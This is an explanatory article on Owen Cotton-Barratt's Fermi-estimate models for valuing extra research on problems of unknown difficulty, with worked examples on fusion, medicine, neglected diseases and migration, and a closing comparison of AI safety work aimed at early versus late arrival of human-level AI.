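# Owen Cotton-Barratt's Fermi estimates of the value of AI safety research and other one-off problems

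## Estimating the chance of solving a problem of unknown difficulty

In 2014 and 2015 the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt built simple models for estimating how much good an extra dollar or researcher does on a problem of unknown difficulty. The models are used to make Fermi estimates, which are rough calculations that combine a few guessed inputs and are meant to be close to the right order of magnitude. He applied them to fusion power, medicine and migration, and then to research on making artificial intelligence safe.

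At the time, Cotton-Barratt was lead researcher at the Global Priorities Project, a new group that advised policy makers and philanthropists on how to choose between problems. According to *Conversation with Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Global Priorities Project* (Grace, 2014), it had about one and a half full-time staff, and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) employed some of the people who did the work. FHI opened in 2005 to study "long term and big picture questions for humanity" (Oxford Martin School, *The Future of Humanity Institute*) and has since closed (Sandberg, 2024, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*).

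The models grew out of the project's work on unprecedented technological risks. Cotton-Barratt explained the difficulty to Grace using nuclear fusion, where people have some idea how good it would be but not much idea how hard it is. Governments have to set a fusion budget anyway, and any budget implies a guess about the chance of success. He wanted to make that guess explicit so that others could argue with it. He presented his first models at All Souls College, Oxford, in a 2014 talk called *Prioritising under uncertainty*. By February 2015 there were enough essays on the subject for him to write a guide, *Project overview* (2015).

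### One-off problems

The basic model appears in the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, which opens with four hard problems: building an economical fusion reactor, settling the Goldbach conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes), producing a machine superintelligence, and writing down a concrete description of human values. Giving every child a laptop is also hard, but an analyst can estimate the total cost from the price of buying and delivering one laptop. The total work of proofreading a long book is also fairly predictable, because the pages are similar enough to one another.

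The difficulty of a one-off problem can't be estimated by multiplication, because solving it again is trivial after the first time and no class of similar tasks shows how much work the first solution will take. Research questions are the main example, and Cotton-Barratt thought that lobbying for a lasting policy change might also qualify. Splitting the problem into parts helps less than one might hope, because a single part may contain nearly all the difficulty. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra proved a weaker version of the Goldbach conjecture, in which the two numbers being added don't have to be prime but must each have an odd number of prime factors, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026). This is progress, but it doesn't show how much work the full conjecture still needs.

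### The box model

Cotton-Barratt starts by assuming that each problem has a difficulty D, and that spending on it achieves nothing until the total reaches D, when the problem is completely solved. He recognizes that this is crude, since resources differ in quality and researchers can be lucky or unlucky, but he expects a more careful treatment to change the estimates little.

Nobody knows D beforehand, so the model has to include uncertainty about it. Cotton-Barratt's rough test for whether someone is uncertain enough to use the model is that they put no more than 30% of their probability on any range from X to 10X. Their probability distribution is then a broad, fairly smooth hump on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal ratios. He approximates the hump with a rectangle, which spreads the probability evenly on that scale between x, the spending at which a solution first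 becomes plausible, and y, the spending by which it should have been found. The rectangle needs both edges because a flat line extending forever in both directions is not a probability distribution. In the example he drew, the rectangle was seldom wrong by much more than a factor of two over the central range.

The rest is short algebra. On a scale of natural logarithms the box has width ln(y/x), and the chance of success by the time spending reaches z is the share of the box to the left of z:

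chance of success by z = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

Suppose x is 1 researcher-year and y is 10,000. The box spans four factors of ten, each with a quarter of the probability, so 100 researcher-years give an even chance of success. Cotton-Barratt calls the returns logarithmic because any doubling of total resources adds the same amount to the chance of success, whether from 1 to 2 researcher-years or from 4,000 to 8,000.

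Differentiating the formula gives the chance that one more unit succeeds, 1/(z ln(y/x)), as it looks before anybody starts. Most real decisions come later, when people have already spent z and failed. Their failure rules out every difficulty below z, so the model cuts off that part of the box and scales up what remains:

chance of success from the next unit = 1 / (z ln(y/z))

The lower edge x no longer appears in the formula, so after years of failed effort nobody needs to guess the spending level at which the problem first looked solvable. The formula still assumes that the problem is certain to be solved by the time total spending reaches y. If it isn't, the result needs to be multiplied by p, the chance of a solution by that point.

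If a problem has received 100 researcher-years of work without being solved, and there is an even chance of solving it by the time the total reaches 10,000, then p is 0.5 and ln(y/z) is ln(100), or about 4.6. The next researcher-year has a chance of 0.5/(100 × 4.6), or about 0.11%, of solving the problem. Doubling the total to 200 researcher-years gives a chance of 0.5 × ln(2)/ln(100), or about 7.5%.

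The estimate is much more sensitive to z than to y. Raising y tenfold to 100,000, with p still at 0.5, lowers the value of the next researcher-year by only a third, because y appears only inside a logarithm. Lowering z tenfold to 10 raises that value almost sevenfold. An estimator with limited time should therefore spend it finding out how much work people have already done, which can at least be researched because it is in the past.

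Kwa (2022), in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range*, used the same reasoning to argue more broadly that most problems worth considering should lie within a factor of ten of a baseline, which he took to be a 10% chance of success per doubling of resources. A single doubling would solve a problem ten times easier than the baseline, and such problems are rare. A problem ten times harder would need about a thousand times the resources for a 10% chance of success, and Kwa thought humanity could do better than that even at starting a colony on Mars.

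Readers disputed this in the comments below the essay. One exchange considered whether a high-school student who has spent 100 hours failing to solve a mathematics problem has more than a 1% chance of solving it in the next 100 hours. The chance is probably above 1% if the student might stumble on a trick or learn something new, but a lower estimate could be reasonable for a student who has already tried every available tool. The estimate for a research field therefore depends largely on whether the field is like the student who can still learn, as the box model assumes.

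### The Pareto alternative

Before turning to the box, Cotton-Barratt considered a more principled starting point. Someone who knows nothing about a problem has no idea of its scale, so their beliefs about its difficulty should look the same whatever units they measure it in, and only a power law has that property. Once z units have failed to solve the problem, those beliefs follow a Pareto distribution, which has a long tail of very high difficulties. The chance that the next unit succeeds is then α/z, where α sets how thick the tail is.

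He credits the idea to Benja Fallenstein, a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Alex Mennen, then a student at Berkeley. They wanted to predict when people will be able to see clearly how much work remains before artificial general intelligence (AGI), rather than when AGI will arrive. MIRI's *New Paper* describes this as predicting when AI "will start taxiing to the runway". *Predicting AGI* (Fallenstein and Mennen 2013) gives three grounds for the Pareto curve. It follows from dimensional analysis, it is linked to the family of stable distributions, and it results from Laplace's rule of succession (a rule for predicting an event from its past record) when the event has a constant but unknown chance of happening in each period.

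Both models contain the factor 1/z because they spread probability over ratios of effort. One more unit of effort increases the total by 10% when people have already put in 10 units, but by only 0.01% when they have put in 10,000. With α set to about 0.11 to match the worked example, the Pareto model gives a doubling of effort a 7.2% chance of success, compared with 7.5% in the box model.

The two models differ after a long run of failure. Under the Pareto curve, the next doubling of effort always has the same chance of success as the last. In a box without p, that chance keeps rising, until at 5,000 researcher-years the model implies that a solution is certain within the next 5,000, which is absurd. Including p mostly fixes this, because 4,900 more fruitless researcher-years would lower p from 0.5 to about 0.13.

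Cotton-Barratt preferred the box because people find it easier to guess an upper limit than a shape parameter, but he suggested estimating α from a broad class of problems that people have solved. Kwa mentions evidence of roughly the right kind. Mathematicians resolve about the same percentage of open conjectures each year, while the number of mathematicians has grown roughly exponentially. Under a Pareto curve, exponentially growing effort would produce just such a steady yearly rate.

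### Where the model fails

Some problems require a minimum amount of work. If a project combines a part of unknown difficulty with 1,000 units of routine work, no amount below 1,000 can succeed, and the most likely difficulties may be clustered just above that. Cotton-Barratt suggests in the Global Priorities Project essay that returns might still be roughly logarithmic well beyond the minimum. A comment under Kwa's essay gives the example of a COVID-19 vaccine, on which nobody had spent anything when the disease emerged. Going from $1 million to $2 million would have achieved nothing, whereas going from $100 billion to $200 billion could have made a difference, because neither of the smaller sums could pay to distribute doses to billions of people.

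A ceiling has the opposite effect. If a slow, repetitive method is sure to work after spending 100,000 units, the only uncertainty is whether a quicker one exists. Returns are then roughly logarithmic at lower levels of spending, with a spike of probability at 100,000. Cotton-Barratt pointed out that in both cases the estimator knows something definite about the difficulty, so the assumption of ignorance no longer fully holds. This is a fair defence of the mathematics, but it also narrows the model's use, since people who work on a problem usually know something of this sort.

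The problem may also be impossible. One reader asked how long Cotton-Barratt expected to practise before getting a levitation spell from *Harry Potter* to work. Cotton-Barratt conceded that the essay should have stated its assumption that the goal is achievable, and suggested estimating the chance that it is and multiplying by that. He saw hardly any need to work out how this chance will fall with future failures, because today's decision depends on today's estimate. The worked example supports this over short periods, since another 100 researcher-years without success would lower p only from 0.5 to 0.46.

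A harder case is a problem that is solvable but plainly not about to be solved. The formula gives the very next unit some chance of success, yet nobody believes that an extra $100 will produce fusion power today. Cotton-Barratt accepted this point but argued that it matters less than it seems to. The decision depends on what the extra money changes in the long run, and since later work builds on earlier work, money spent now can bring the solution closer even if it is decades away. His formula for the value of extra work rests on this argument. Coefficient Giving's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* presents a later model of ignorance that addresses this case directly. It also starts from the failure to build AGI so far, and notes that the model extends easily to the belief that AGI will not come in the next six years but might come at any time after that.

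The model may overvalue very neglected problems. As z approaches zero, 1/z grows without limit, so the model's estimates of cost-effectiveness are highest for problems nobody has worked on. One of Kwa's readers had looked into adaptation to extreme heat as a cause for donors and found no organisations to fund. Such neglect may be a sign that money cannot yet buy progress, which the formula does not take into account.

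### From single problems to whole fields

The logarithmic curve describes only an expectation. It would not be visible in the history of a single problem, which stays unsolved until the day it is solved. Cotton-Barratt went on to argue that the curve should be visible in hindsight in a field with many different problems, and he called this the law of logarithmic returns. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher had already used the name in a 1997 chapter, *The law of logarithmic returns and its implications*. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nicholas Rescher*, Rescher's law is that knowledge grows as the logarithm of available information, so exponential growth in information yields only linear growth in knowledge.

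Cotton-Barratt's *Theory behind logarithmic returns* explains logarithmic returns by assuming that the difficulties of a field's problems range fairly evenly over several orders of magnitude, that harder problems are not systematically more valuable, and that no single discovery dwarfs the rest. For example, if a field has ten problems that cost about 1 unit each, ten that cost about 10 and ten that cost about 100, researchers who start with the easiest will spend about 10 units on the first batch, 100 on the next and 1,000 on the last. Each tenfold increase in spending therefore solves about ten more problems and adds roughly the same benefit.

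Real researchers don't know which problems are easiest, so Cotton-Barratt checked two extremes. With perfect knowledge, they would start with the problems that have the best ratio of benefit to cost. Those ratios also span several orders of magnitude, so a similar argument applies. With no knowledge, they might divide their effort equally among all the problems. He tried this in a spreadsheet with 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the one before. As total spending rose from 1,000 to 2,000 units, the value of an extra unit fell by a factor of only about 1.4, whereas logarithmic returns would have halved it. The fall was smaller because each solved problem freed effort for those that remained. With 200 problems, spread over a wider range of difficulty, the factor was 1.9.

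He doubted that this distortion matters much in practice, because a growing field usually finds new questions faster than it runs out of old ones. He acknowledged exceptions such as the classification of finite simple groups, a very large algebra project with a definite end, and warned that the law can break down near the beginning or end of a field. The warning about beginnings is the bigger problem, because donors most want estimates for young fields.

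*Part 4: The law of logarithmic returns* (2015) draws its evidence from drug approvals, experience curves (the tendency of unit costs to fall by a steady percentage each time cumulative production doubles), quality of life and the history of research. Scannell, writing for the OECD, reports that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, fell roughly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010. Under the law, the yield of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to total spending so far, so the law predicts a drop of that size if cumulative spending grew a hundredfold. But the decline stopped around 2010, and the modest recovery since then has come with fewer eligible patients per new drug, which makes the number of approvals a poor measure of benefit.

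Other fields show a similar slowdown. In *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, Clancy reviews data on computer chips, agriculture, health and whole economies, and finds considerable agreement that, on the usual measures, progress slows when research effort stays constant. This supports diminishing returns in general but is weaker evidence for logarithmic returns, because a square-root curve also flattens as spending grows. The two curves give very different values for an extra dollar in a field where a great deal has already been spent.

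## What an extra dollar is worth: the formula and its worked examples

Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, values extra research by how much sooner the solution arrives. The chance that an extra dollar solves a problem isn't enough to show what the dollar is worth, because somebody will usually solve a solvable problem eventually without that dollar. On this view, finding a malaria vaccine two years early is worth two years of prevented malaria, rather than all the malaria the vaccine will ever prevent. He makes an exception for problems with no continuing benefit, such as breaking a cipher to read a single message.

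### Deriving the formula

Suppose total spending on a problem would reach its difficulty in year n, when the yearly budget is R(n). A dollar added today stays in the total, so the total reaches the difficulty 1/R(n) years sooner. If the world is spending $5 billion a year on fusion when fusion is solved, an extra $5 million today brings the solution forward by a thousandth of a year, or about nine hours.

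If having the solution is worth B per year, the gain is B/R(n). Nobody knows which year the solution will arrive, so Cotton-Barratt multiplies the gain for each year by the chance of a solution in that year and adds up the results.

He then simplifies the sum with two assumptions. The first is that yearly funding has always grown at a constant rate f and will continue to, which makes total spending so far, z, about R(0)/f. The second is the box model, in which every doubling of total spending adds the same chance of success. Under constant growth, each doubling takes the same number of years, so the chance of a solution is the same every year, at pf/ln(y/z), until total spending reaches y.

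The gain from the extra dollar shrinks over the same period, because the dollar is a smaller and smaller share of a growing budget. If time is continuous, the gain in year t is B/R(0) multiplied by e^(−ft). Adding this up until spending reaches y, and multiplying by the yearly chance, gives:

value of an extra dollar = pB / (R(0) ln(y/z)) × (1 − z/y)

The growth rate has dropped out. Faster growth makes an early solution more likely, but it also makes today's dollar a smaller share of later budgets, and the two effects cancel. The last factor is 0.99 when y is 100 times z and 0.9 when y is ten times z, so Cotton-Barratt leaves it out of the version he recommends for a first estimate:

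value of an extra dollar ≈ pB / (R(0) ln(y/z))

### Choosing the four inputs

A week later he published a guide, *Make your own cost-effectiveness Fermi estimates for one-off problems* (2014), and invited readers to try the formula on problems of their own.

R(0) is the total resources going into the problem each year, measured in dollars, researcher-years or any other unit, and the formula gives the value of one more unit. R(0) includes the work of people who contribute in their spare time. It should also include some allowance for talent, because doubling a field's budget doesn't double the number of equally good people in it. If work aimed at something else is partly relevant, the estimator counts the fraction equivalent to dedicated work.

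B is the yearly benefit of a solution, also in any unit. The estimator guesses p and y/z together by choosing a middling probability of success, perhaps between 0.2 and 0.8, and estimating what multiple of the total spending so far it would take to reach it. According to the guide, a solution within the next decade or two should be plausible, even if unlikely, so Cotton-Barratt would want a different model for colonising the stars.

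A reader, TomStocker, asked whether R(0) should be total past spending rather than annual spending. Cotton-Barratt replied that it should be annual, and that the total follows from the model's assumption of steady growth. For example, an annual fusion budget of $5 billion growing at 5% a year implies past spending of about $100 billion. The same calculation could be badly wrong for a field whose budget has just jumped.

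Another reader, Luke_A_Somers, thought the model would be more general if it left out time and used only total effort and the chance of success per unit of effort. Cotton-Barratt's first model had done essentially that. Cotton-Barratt replied that cost-effectiveness depends on how much later the work would otherwise get done, so the analysis has to include time somewhere.

One reader applied the guide to planned doctoral research on the adder's-tongue fern, which is hard to count because one plant can send up several stalks. The reader estimated that each day of work would improve population estimates by 1.6%, and multiplied this by 30 days to predict an improvement of about 50%. But the formula gives the value of only the next unit of work, and 30 days was five times the yearly effort the reader had entered. Cotton-Barratt objected instead that "more accurate estimates" did not specify a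 benefit clearly enough for the model to work.

### Fusion and three other trials

For fusion, Cotton-Barratt found a figure of $1.5 billion a year for current spending in a quick search, and raised it to $5 billion to allow for inputs other than money. He guessed that working fusion would be worth $1,000 billion a year, a little over 1% of the world economy, and that there was an even chance of success by the time total spending had grown a hundredfold. An extra dollar is therefore worth 0.5 × 1,000 / (5 × ln(100)), or about $22.

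He took this as a sign that the world may be spending far too little on fusion. According to his article, a society should spend about pB/ln(y/z) a year if the benefit grows at the rate of interest and funding rises smoothly. With his fusion inputs, that is about $109 billion, the level at which an extra dollar would return just one dollar.

His other trials appear in the comments on the guide.

| Problem | R(0) | B | p | y/z | Result |
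|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion power | $5bn | $1,000bn | 0.5 | 100 | $22 per dollar |
| Self-driving cars | $0.5bn | $200bn | 0.8 | 10 | $139 per dollar |
| Open borders | $5bn | $2,500bn | 0.3 | 400 | $25 per dollar |
| Anti-ageing medicine | $1bn | 250m healthy life-years | 0.2 | 300 | $114 per healthy life-year |

The self-driving estimate combines a reader's guesses for p and y/z with money figures from the researcher Paul Christiano. Of the four estimates, only this one changes much when the omitted factor is included, falling from $139 to $125.

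The open-borders estimate concerns lobbying to let 5% of the population of poor countries emigrate. Cotton-Barratt thought success would be reasonably likely if campaigners had $1,000 a year for each of the roughly 2 billion people in rich countries, which is 400 times his guess for current resources. He was very unsure of that guess, and put the true figure at no less than hundreds of millions of dollars and no more than tens of billions. If success still required $2,000 billion a year, an extra dollar would be worth about $181 with current resources of $500 million, or about $4 with $50 billion. He noted that the model suits lobbying less well than research, because eventual success isn't inevitable.

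For anti-ageing medicine, the goal was to stop most of the ageing processes in cells. Cotton-Barratt assumed that 100 million people die each year and that success would give a quarter of them ten more healthy years. About 56 million people actually died each year at the time. With that figure, the yearly benefit falls to 140 million healthy life-years, and the cost per healthy life-year rises from $114 to about $204.

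This correction is small compared with his own uncertainty. In the Effective Altruism Forum copy of the guide, he said that an earlier estimate he had made for a conference talk was "a couple of orders of magnitude better". That is a difference of about a hundred times, which would put the earlier estimate at about $1 per healthy life-year. He suspected the truth was somewhere in between.

### Testing the assumptions

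Cotton-Barratt expected his assumptions to cause an error of no more than a factor of two or three in most cases. That is probably too optimistic for the assumption that other funders do not react. He recognised that extra money might attract more funding by showing that a problem is worth working on, or drive funding away by using up the best opportunities. He thought the two effects might roughly balance, but he had no data.

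The size of the possible error depends on how soon other funders respond. Most of the $22 expected benefit comes from the extra dollar keeping the fusion field slightly ahead for decades. Suppose fusion funding grows by 5% a year and another funder responds to the extra dollar by withdrawing one a year later. The field is then a dollar ahead for only one year, and the expected benefit falls to about $1.10, plus whatever the withdrawn dollar achieves elsewhere.

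A smaller correction raises the value of an extra dollar. When a solution comes early, the money that would have paid for the last of the work can be spent on something else. Cotton-Barratt valued this benefit at roughly pVf/(i ln(y/z)), where i is the interest rate and V is how useful the freed money is compared with the donor's own. For fusion, with 5% growth in funding, 3% interest and V at 0.8, it adds about 14 cents to the $22. He thought the correction would rarely change an answer by more than a factor of two.

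The formula also assumes that a solution is worth the same in today's terms whenever it arrives. This is reasonable if the benefit grows with the economy and the economy grows at about the discount rate. If the benefit loses value at a net rate of d per year, the result shrinks by a factor of about f/(f + d), where f is the growth rate of funding, so f drops out of the formula only when d is zero. If d equals f, the value of a dollar spent on fusion halves to about $11. If funding grows at only 1% and the net discount rate is 5%, the value falls to less than $4.

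Finally, the formula treats the solution as arriving all at once. This may be fair for a mathematical proof, but partial progress on ageing or traffic accidents would be valuable long before anyone solved the whole problem. The formula is also hard to apply when a benefit has no obvious yearly value. When a reader asked about existential risks, for which B might be nearly infinite, Cotton-Barratt said that comparing them with other causes would require extra tools.

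### Medical research

Medicine has better data than fusion, and Cotton-Barratt's colleagues used that data to test both the formula and the related idea that returns across a field are logarithmic. Giving What We Can's *How valuable is medical research?* (2014) describes his estimate for medicine as a whole. He was also director of research at Giving What We Can, which advises people on how to give effectively.

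The estimate starts from yearly inputs worth $600 billion, of which about $270 billion is money spent directly on research. Life expectancy had been rising by about two years per decade. Cotton-Barratt credited research with a quarter of that rise, or 0.05 healthy life-years per person for each year of research, and assumed that 3 billion people benefit. He supposed that 1 in 70 of them die in a given year and counted only those people, which gave a total of about 2 million healthy life-years.

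An extra year's worth of research would keep medicine ahead of where it would otherwise have been, but the lead becomes less valuable as funding grows. If funding grows at 3% a year, the benefits over all future years add up to about 33 times the first year's. The estimated cost is then about $8,500 per healthy life-year, with a rough 90% interval from $2,000 to $36,000. The growth rate doesn't cancel out here, because the estimate starts from an observed yearly rate of progress. At 5% growth, the multiplier would be 20 and the cost about $14,000.

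The assumption that 1 in 70 people die each year may also explain the 100 million deaths in the anti-ageing estimate, since a seventieth of 7 billion is 100 million. That rate would be correct for a population of constant size with a life expectancy of 70, but the world's population was growing and relatively young. A lower death rate would make medical research look somewhat less cost-effective too. Even so, the cost of a healthy life-year would probably stay well below the $50,000 or so that Britain's National Health Service will typically pay for one, according to Giving What We Can.

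Max Dalton, a research intern who worked with Cotton-Barratt, applied the one-off formula to diseases that mainly affect poor countries. Drug companies have little reason to study them, so he expected a high burden of disease and low spending. He measured benefits in disability-adjusted life years, which count years of healthy life lost to illness and early death.

For research into neglected diseases as a whole, Cotton-Barratt's median estimate was 13.9 of these years saved per $1,000, or about $72 each. Giving What We Can's top charities were saving about 20 per $1,000, or $50 each. The 95% interval for research was 1.43 to 130 per $1,000, so research might have been much better or much worse than the charities.

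The differences between diseases were larger still. The estimates ranged from 121 years per $1,000 for research on diarrhoeal diseases to 0.058 for research on leprosy. Salmonella was second at 74, but with an interval from 1.3 to 4,179. Dalton attributed the differences mainly to the burden of each disease, which was 89 million years annually for diarrhoeal diseases and 5,500 for leprosy.

Dalton's figures suggest that the difficulty of the research had very little effect on the ranking, so the model in effect ranked these diseases by burden divided by spending. Dividing the burden of diarrhoeal diseases by the $127 million spent each year on research gives about 700 years per $1,000. Dalton then assumed that 10% more money produces only about 3.5% more research, because talented people are also scarce, which reduces the figure to 245. Adjusting for difficulty roughly halves it. The difficulty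 factor for salmonella is also about a half, compared with 0.11 for fusion.

Dalton acknowledged that the model assumes new research, rather than existing treatments, will eradicate each disease. If cheap existing treatments could eradicate a disease ten years before a vaccine was ready, developing the vaccine two years sooner would achieve almost nothing, yet the model would count two full years of the disease's burden as averted. He thought the results were a good reason to do more detailed research, but not to move money.

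### The three-factor framework

Charities were already using an informal version of this reasoning, which judges a cause by its scale, neglectedness and tractability. Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell had developed it around 2013, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's article *ITN framework*. In Cotton-Barratt's formula, B is the scale, 1/R(0) the neglectedness and p/ln(y/z) the tractability.

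Cotton-Barratt had not set out to reproduce the framework, so he took the match as some evidence that it was robust. The evidence is modest, because neglectedness enters the formula through the assumption that difficulty is spread evenly over orders of magnitude. His more useful contribution was a way to quantify tractability, which people had previously judged by impression. The careers charity 80,000 Hours later adopted his quantitative version of the framework, which multiplies the good done per percentage of the problem solved, the percentage solved per percentage increase in resources, and the percentage increase in resources per extra dollar. In *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, 80,000 Hours still looks for problems that are big, solvable and neglected.

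Cotton-Barratt concluded that tractability may matter less than the other two factors. For anti-ageing medicine, he thought that ten times past resources would be too little for a 20% chance of success and 10,000 times would be more than enough, so he chose 300, which gives a cost of $114 per healthy life-year. Using ten would give $46 and using 10,000 would give $184, so a thousandfold range in estimated difficulty produces only a fourfold range in cost.

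This holds only for problems that might be solvable and might be easy. For a problem like sending people to other stars, Cotton-Barratt would multiply the box model's answer by a factor that reflects whether success is at all plausible at the current level of effort. That factor may be close to zero.

In 2022, Kwa turned this observation into a rule of thumb, arguing that most problems fall within a hundredfold range of tractability. He was responding to people who dismiss a 300-fold difference in scale by supposing that the smaller problem might be 100 times more tractable. One reader replied that the range could be at least a million to one among attempts to influence human culture over the very long term, where there is almost no evidence about what works. Another suspected that the range looks narrow partly because of how people define problems. For example, more than 90% of people are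 adequately nourished, but nobody describes global undernourishment as 90% solved.

Lizka's *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs* (2025), a guide to mistakes in back-of-the-envelope calculations of this kind, shows how the rule can go wrong when problems are loosely defined. Suppose a project to vaccinate 100 people is redefined to include 100,000 more in a war zone whom nobody can reach. Its scale rises a thousandfold, but under the rule its tractability can fall at most a hundredfold. The project therefore looks at least ten times better, although the next dollar would still go to the same 100 people.

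Lizka also warns against defining a problem broadly when judging its scale but narrowly when judging its neglectedness. In his anti-ageing estimate, Cotton-Barratt used a broad definition for neglectedness, setting R(0) at $1 billion to include relevant stem-cell research and other science. He also mentioned the SENS Foundation, an anti-ageing charity with a budget of about $4 million a year. If he had counted only that budget and kept the same view of the total resources needed, the cost would have fallen from $114 to about 90 cents per healthy life-year.

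Multiplying separate guesses can mislead even when the boundaries match. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* (2024) describes a box that is equally likely to contain either of two puzzles. One pays $1,000 but has less than a 0.1% chance of being solved within an hour, and the other pays $1 and is almost certain to be solved. The average prize is about $500 and the average chance of success is about one half, so multiplying them values an hour's work at about $250. The hour is worth less than $1, because the large prize comes only with the puzzle that is almost impossible to solve. An estimator who pictures an ambitious solution when guessing B and a modest one when guessing p makes the same mistake.

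## Comparing safety work for early and late AI

Cotton-Barratt's formula values an extra dollar by how much sooner it brings a solution, but a method for keeping human-level AI safe has to be ready when somebody builds such an AI. Finding it five years before then is hardly better than finding it one year before, and finding it five years late may be useless. The formula also requires a yearly benefit, B, and nobody has a good way to compare the value of a lower chance of existential catastrophe (human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential) with that of cheap electricity or longer lives.

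In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) avoids the pricing problem by comparing two kinds of safety work. Both aim to lower the chance of catastrophe, so their values share a unit, which cancels when he divides one by the other.

Cotton-Barratt defines early AI as roughly human-level general AI arriving within 20 years of 2015, and late AI as the same AI arriving 20 to 70 years after 2015. He leaves out later arrivals because work done in 2015 would matter less for them. The 20-year boundary is a guess about where the best strategies diverge. If AI is coming early, he favours direct research, such as work on how to give an AI the right goals, even if researchers have to assume a particular kind of AI to make progress. If it is coming late, there is time to recruit people who will do the research later.

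A reader in the LessWrong discussion of *Allocating risk mitigation across time* asked what safety work for early AI would look like. Cotton-Barratt suggested studying the designs most likely to produce AI, finding ways to contain it, and collecting good data on human values in case AI can easily learn them. He added that all of these could prove useless.

### A model of direct work

The value of a little extra work on either case is the chance that the case arises multiplied by the chance that the work makes the difference. Under logarithmic returns, the chance of making the difference is inversely proportional to the total work done by the deadline. Extra work is therefore more likely to make the difference in whichever case will receive less work overall.

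The model also adjusts for nearsightedness, the loss of usefulness in work done long before anyone can see the problem clearly. The result is:

value of early work / value of late work = (p_early / p_late) × (n_early / n_late) × (r_late / r_early)

Here p is the probability of facing each case, n is the relevance of work done now compared with work done just before AI arrives, and r is the total work each case will receive if it arises. The full version has another factor for the range of each problem's possible difficulty. Cotton-Barratt dropped it because it is usually small. A range of six orders of magnitude for one problem and three for the other would only change the answer by a factor of two.

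### A model of growth

The direct-work model assumes that work today has no effect on how much work other people do later. Cotton-Barratt doubted this, so he built another model with the opposite assumption, in which work attracts more work and the total grows exponentially. If somebody raises the total so far by 1%, it stays 1% higher than it would have been. Under logarithmic returns, that 1% adds the same amount to the chance of success whether the deadline is 10 or 60 years away. The total at the deadline therefore drops out, and only past work, h, matters:

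value of early work / value of late work = (p_early / p_late) × (h_late / h_early)

Cotton-Barratt thought these assumptions were probably unrealistic and that they favoured late work, since they require growth to continue for up to 70 years without levelling off. The model also assumes that work on one case never stimulates work on the other. A LessWrong reader pointed out that money for early-AI research could build a research community that later does more and better work on late AI.

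### The estimates

Cotton-Barratt collected guesses from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute. Eight researchers estimated the probabilities after a discussion. He also collected five estimates of each of the other ratios, made without discussion.

| Ratio | Estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, early to late | 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| Relevance of work now, early to late | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
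| Total work by the deadline, late to early | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
| Past work, late to early | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

A probability ratio of 0.22 means that, if AI is certain to arrive by 2085, it has an 18% chance of arriving by 2035. With median values, the direct-work model gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so extra work on early AI is about 3.3 times as valuable as extra work on late AI. The growth model gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so extra work on late AI is about 1.5 times as valuable as extra work on early AI.

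The inputs matter more than the choice of model. The direct-work model gives about 0.1 with the lowest answer to every question and about 150 with the highest, but a person would have to hold all three extreme views to reach either figure. The range narrows to 1.1 to 8.8 when the highest and lowest answers on relevance and total work are left out and the probability ratio is kept at 0.22.

Cotton-Barratt concluded that the two kinds of work are similarly valuable, meaning that neither is better by several orders of magnitude. An unusually good opportunity in one can therefore easily beat a typical opportunity in the other. His conclusion is a reasonable reading of the medians, although the highest answers nearly contradict it.

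He also concluded that work on late AI is useful mainly for attracting attention and further work, and that people should design it with that in mind. The medians support this conclusion, as late work compares five times better with early work under the growth model than under the direct-work model. This is because most of the work on late AI has yet to be done, and early growth can increase all of it.

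His third conclusion, which he called weak, was that the field should pay more attention to early AI. He checked it by asking which way people are likely to err without a model. People like close, concrete problems, which favours early AI, but they also hate looking silly. Someone who spends 20 years preparing for an event with a 1% chance of happening will very probably seem, in hindsight, to have wasted their time. Cotton-Barratt thought this fear of looking silly was probably the stronger influence. He also worried that if a large and confident early-AI effort predicted a date and AI did not arrive by then, it could be harder to get attention for late AI.

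Finally, he recommended more work on the estimates, because replacing one colleague's answers with another's could reverse the recommendation and hardly anyone had studied these quantities.

### Two warnings in the appendix

Cotton-Barratt warned that the assumption of logarithmic returns was "doing quite a bit of work". If the chance of success instead rose with the square root of total work, a tenfold difference in total work would make an extra unit only about 3.2 times as valuable, and the direct-work result would fall from 3.3 to about 1.0. In the growth model, a 1% boost would be worth more when the total is larger, so the result would fall from 0.66 to about 0.2. The square-root curve is hard to distinguish from a logarithm in the historical data, but it largely removes the case for early AI.

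He also warns against averaging the ratio of the value of early work to that of late work. Suppose early work is equally likely to be ten times or a tenth as valuable as late work. The average ratio of early to late is about 5, which seems to favour early work, but the average ratio of late to early is also about 5. An estimator should instead average the value of each kind of work separately and then divide.

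The same problem affects estimates of total work, r, because the model depends on the average of 1/r rather than the average of r. Suppose early AI will receive either 100 or 10,000 researcher-years of safety work, with equal probability. The average is 5,050, but an extra researcher-year is worth as much as if the total were certain to be about 200, because most of its value comes from the case where the total is only 100.

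### Ord's case for building the field first

The idea of nearsightedness comes from the philosopher Toby Ord. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), he imagines somebody who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer. She might then learn that another risk was more important, that policy would have helped more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the same work anyway. He thought specific research done at the time could easily have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

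Other kinds of work gain from an early start. Correcting a field's direction does more good the sooner it happens, skills last for the rest of a career, and some research has to go through many stages in order. Ord's main example was movement building, where one early hour might produce a hundred hours of later work. He therefore favoured spending the following decade building the field and setting its direction, and doing most of the direct research after that. He made an exception for early research that shows whether a risk is credible or gives the subject academic standing, because he valued those side effects.

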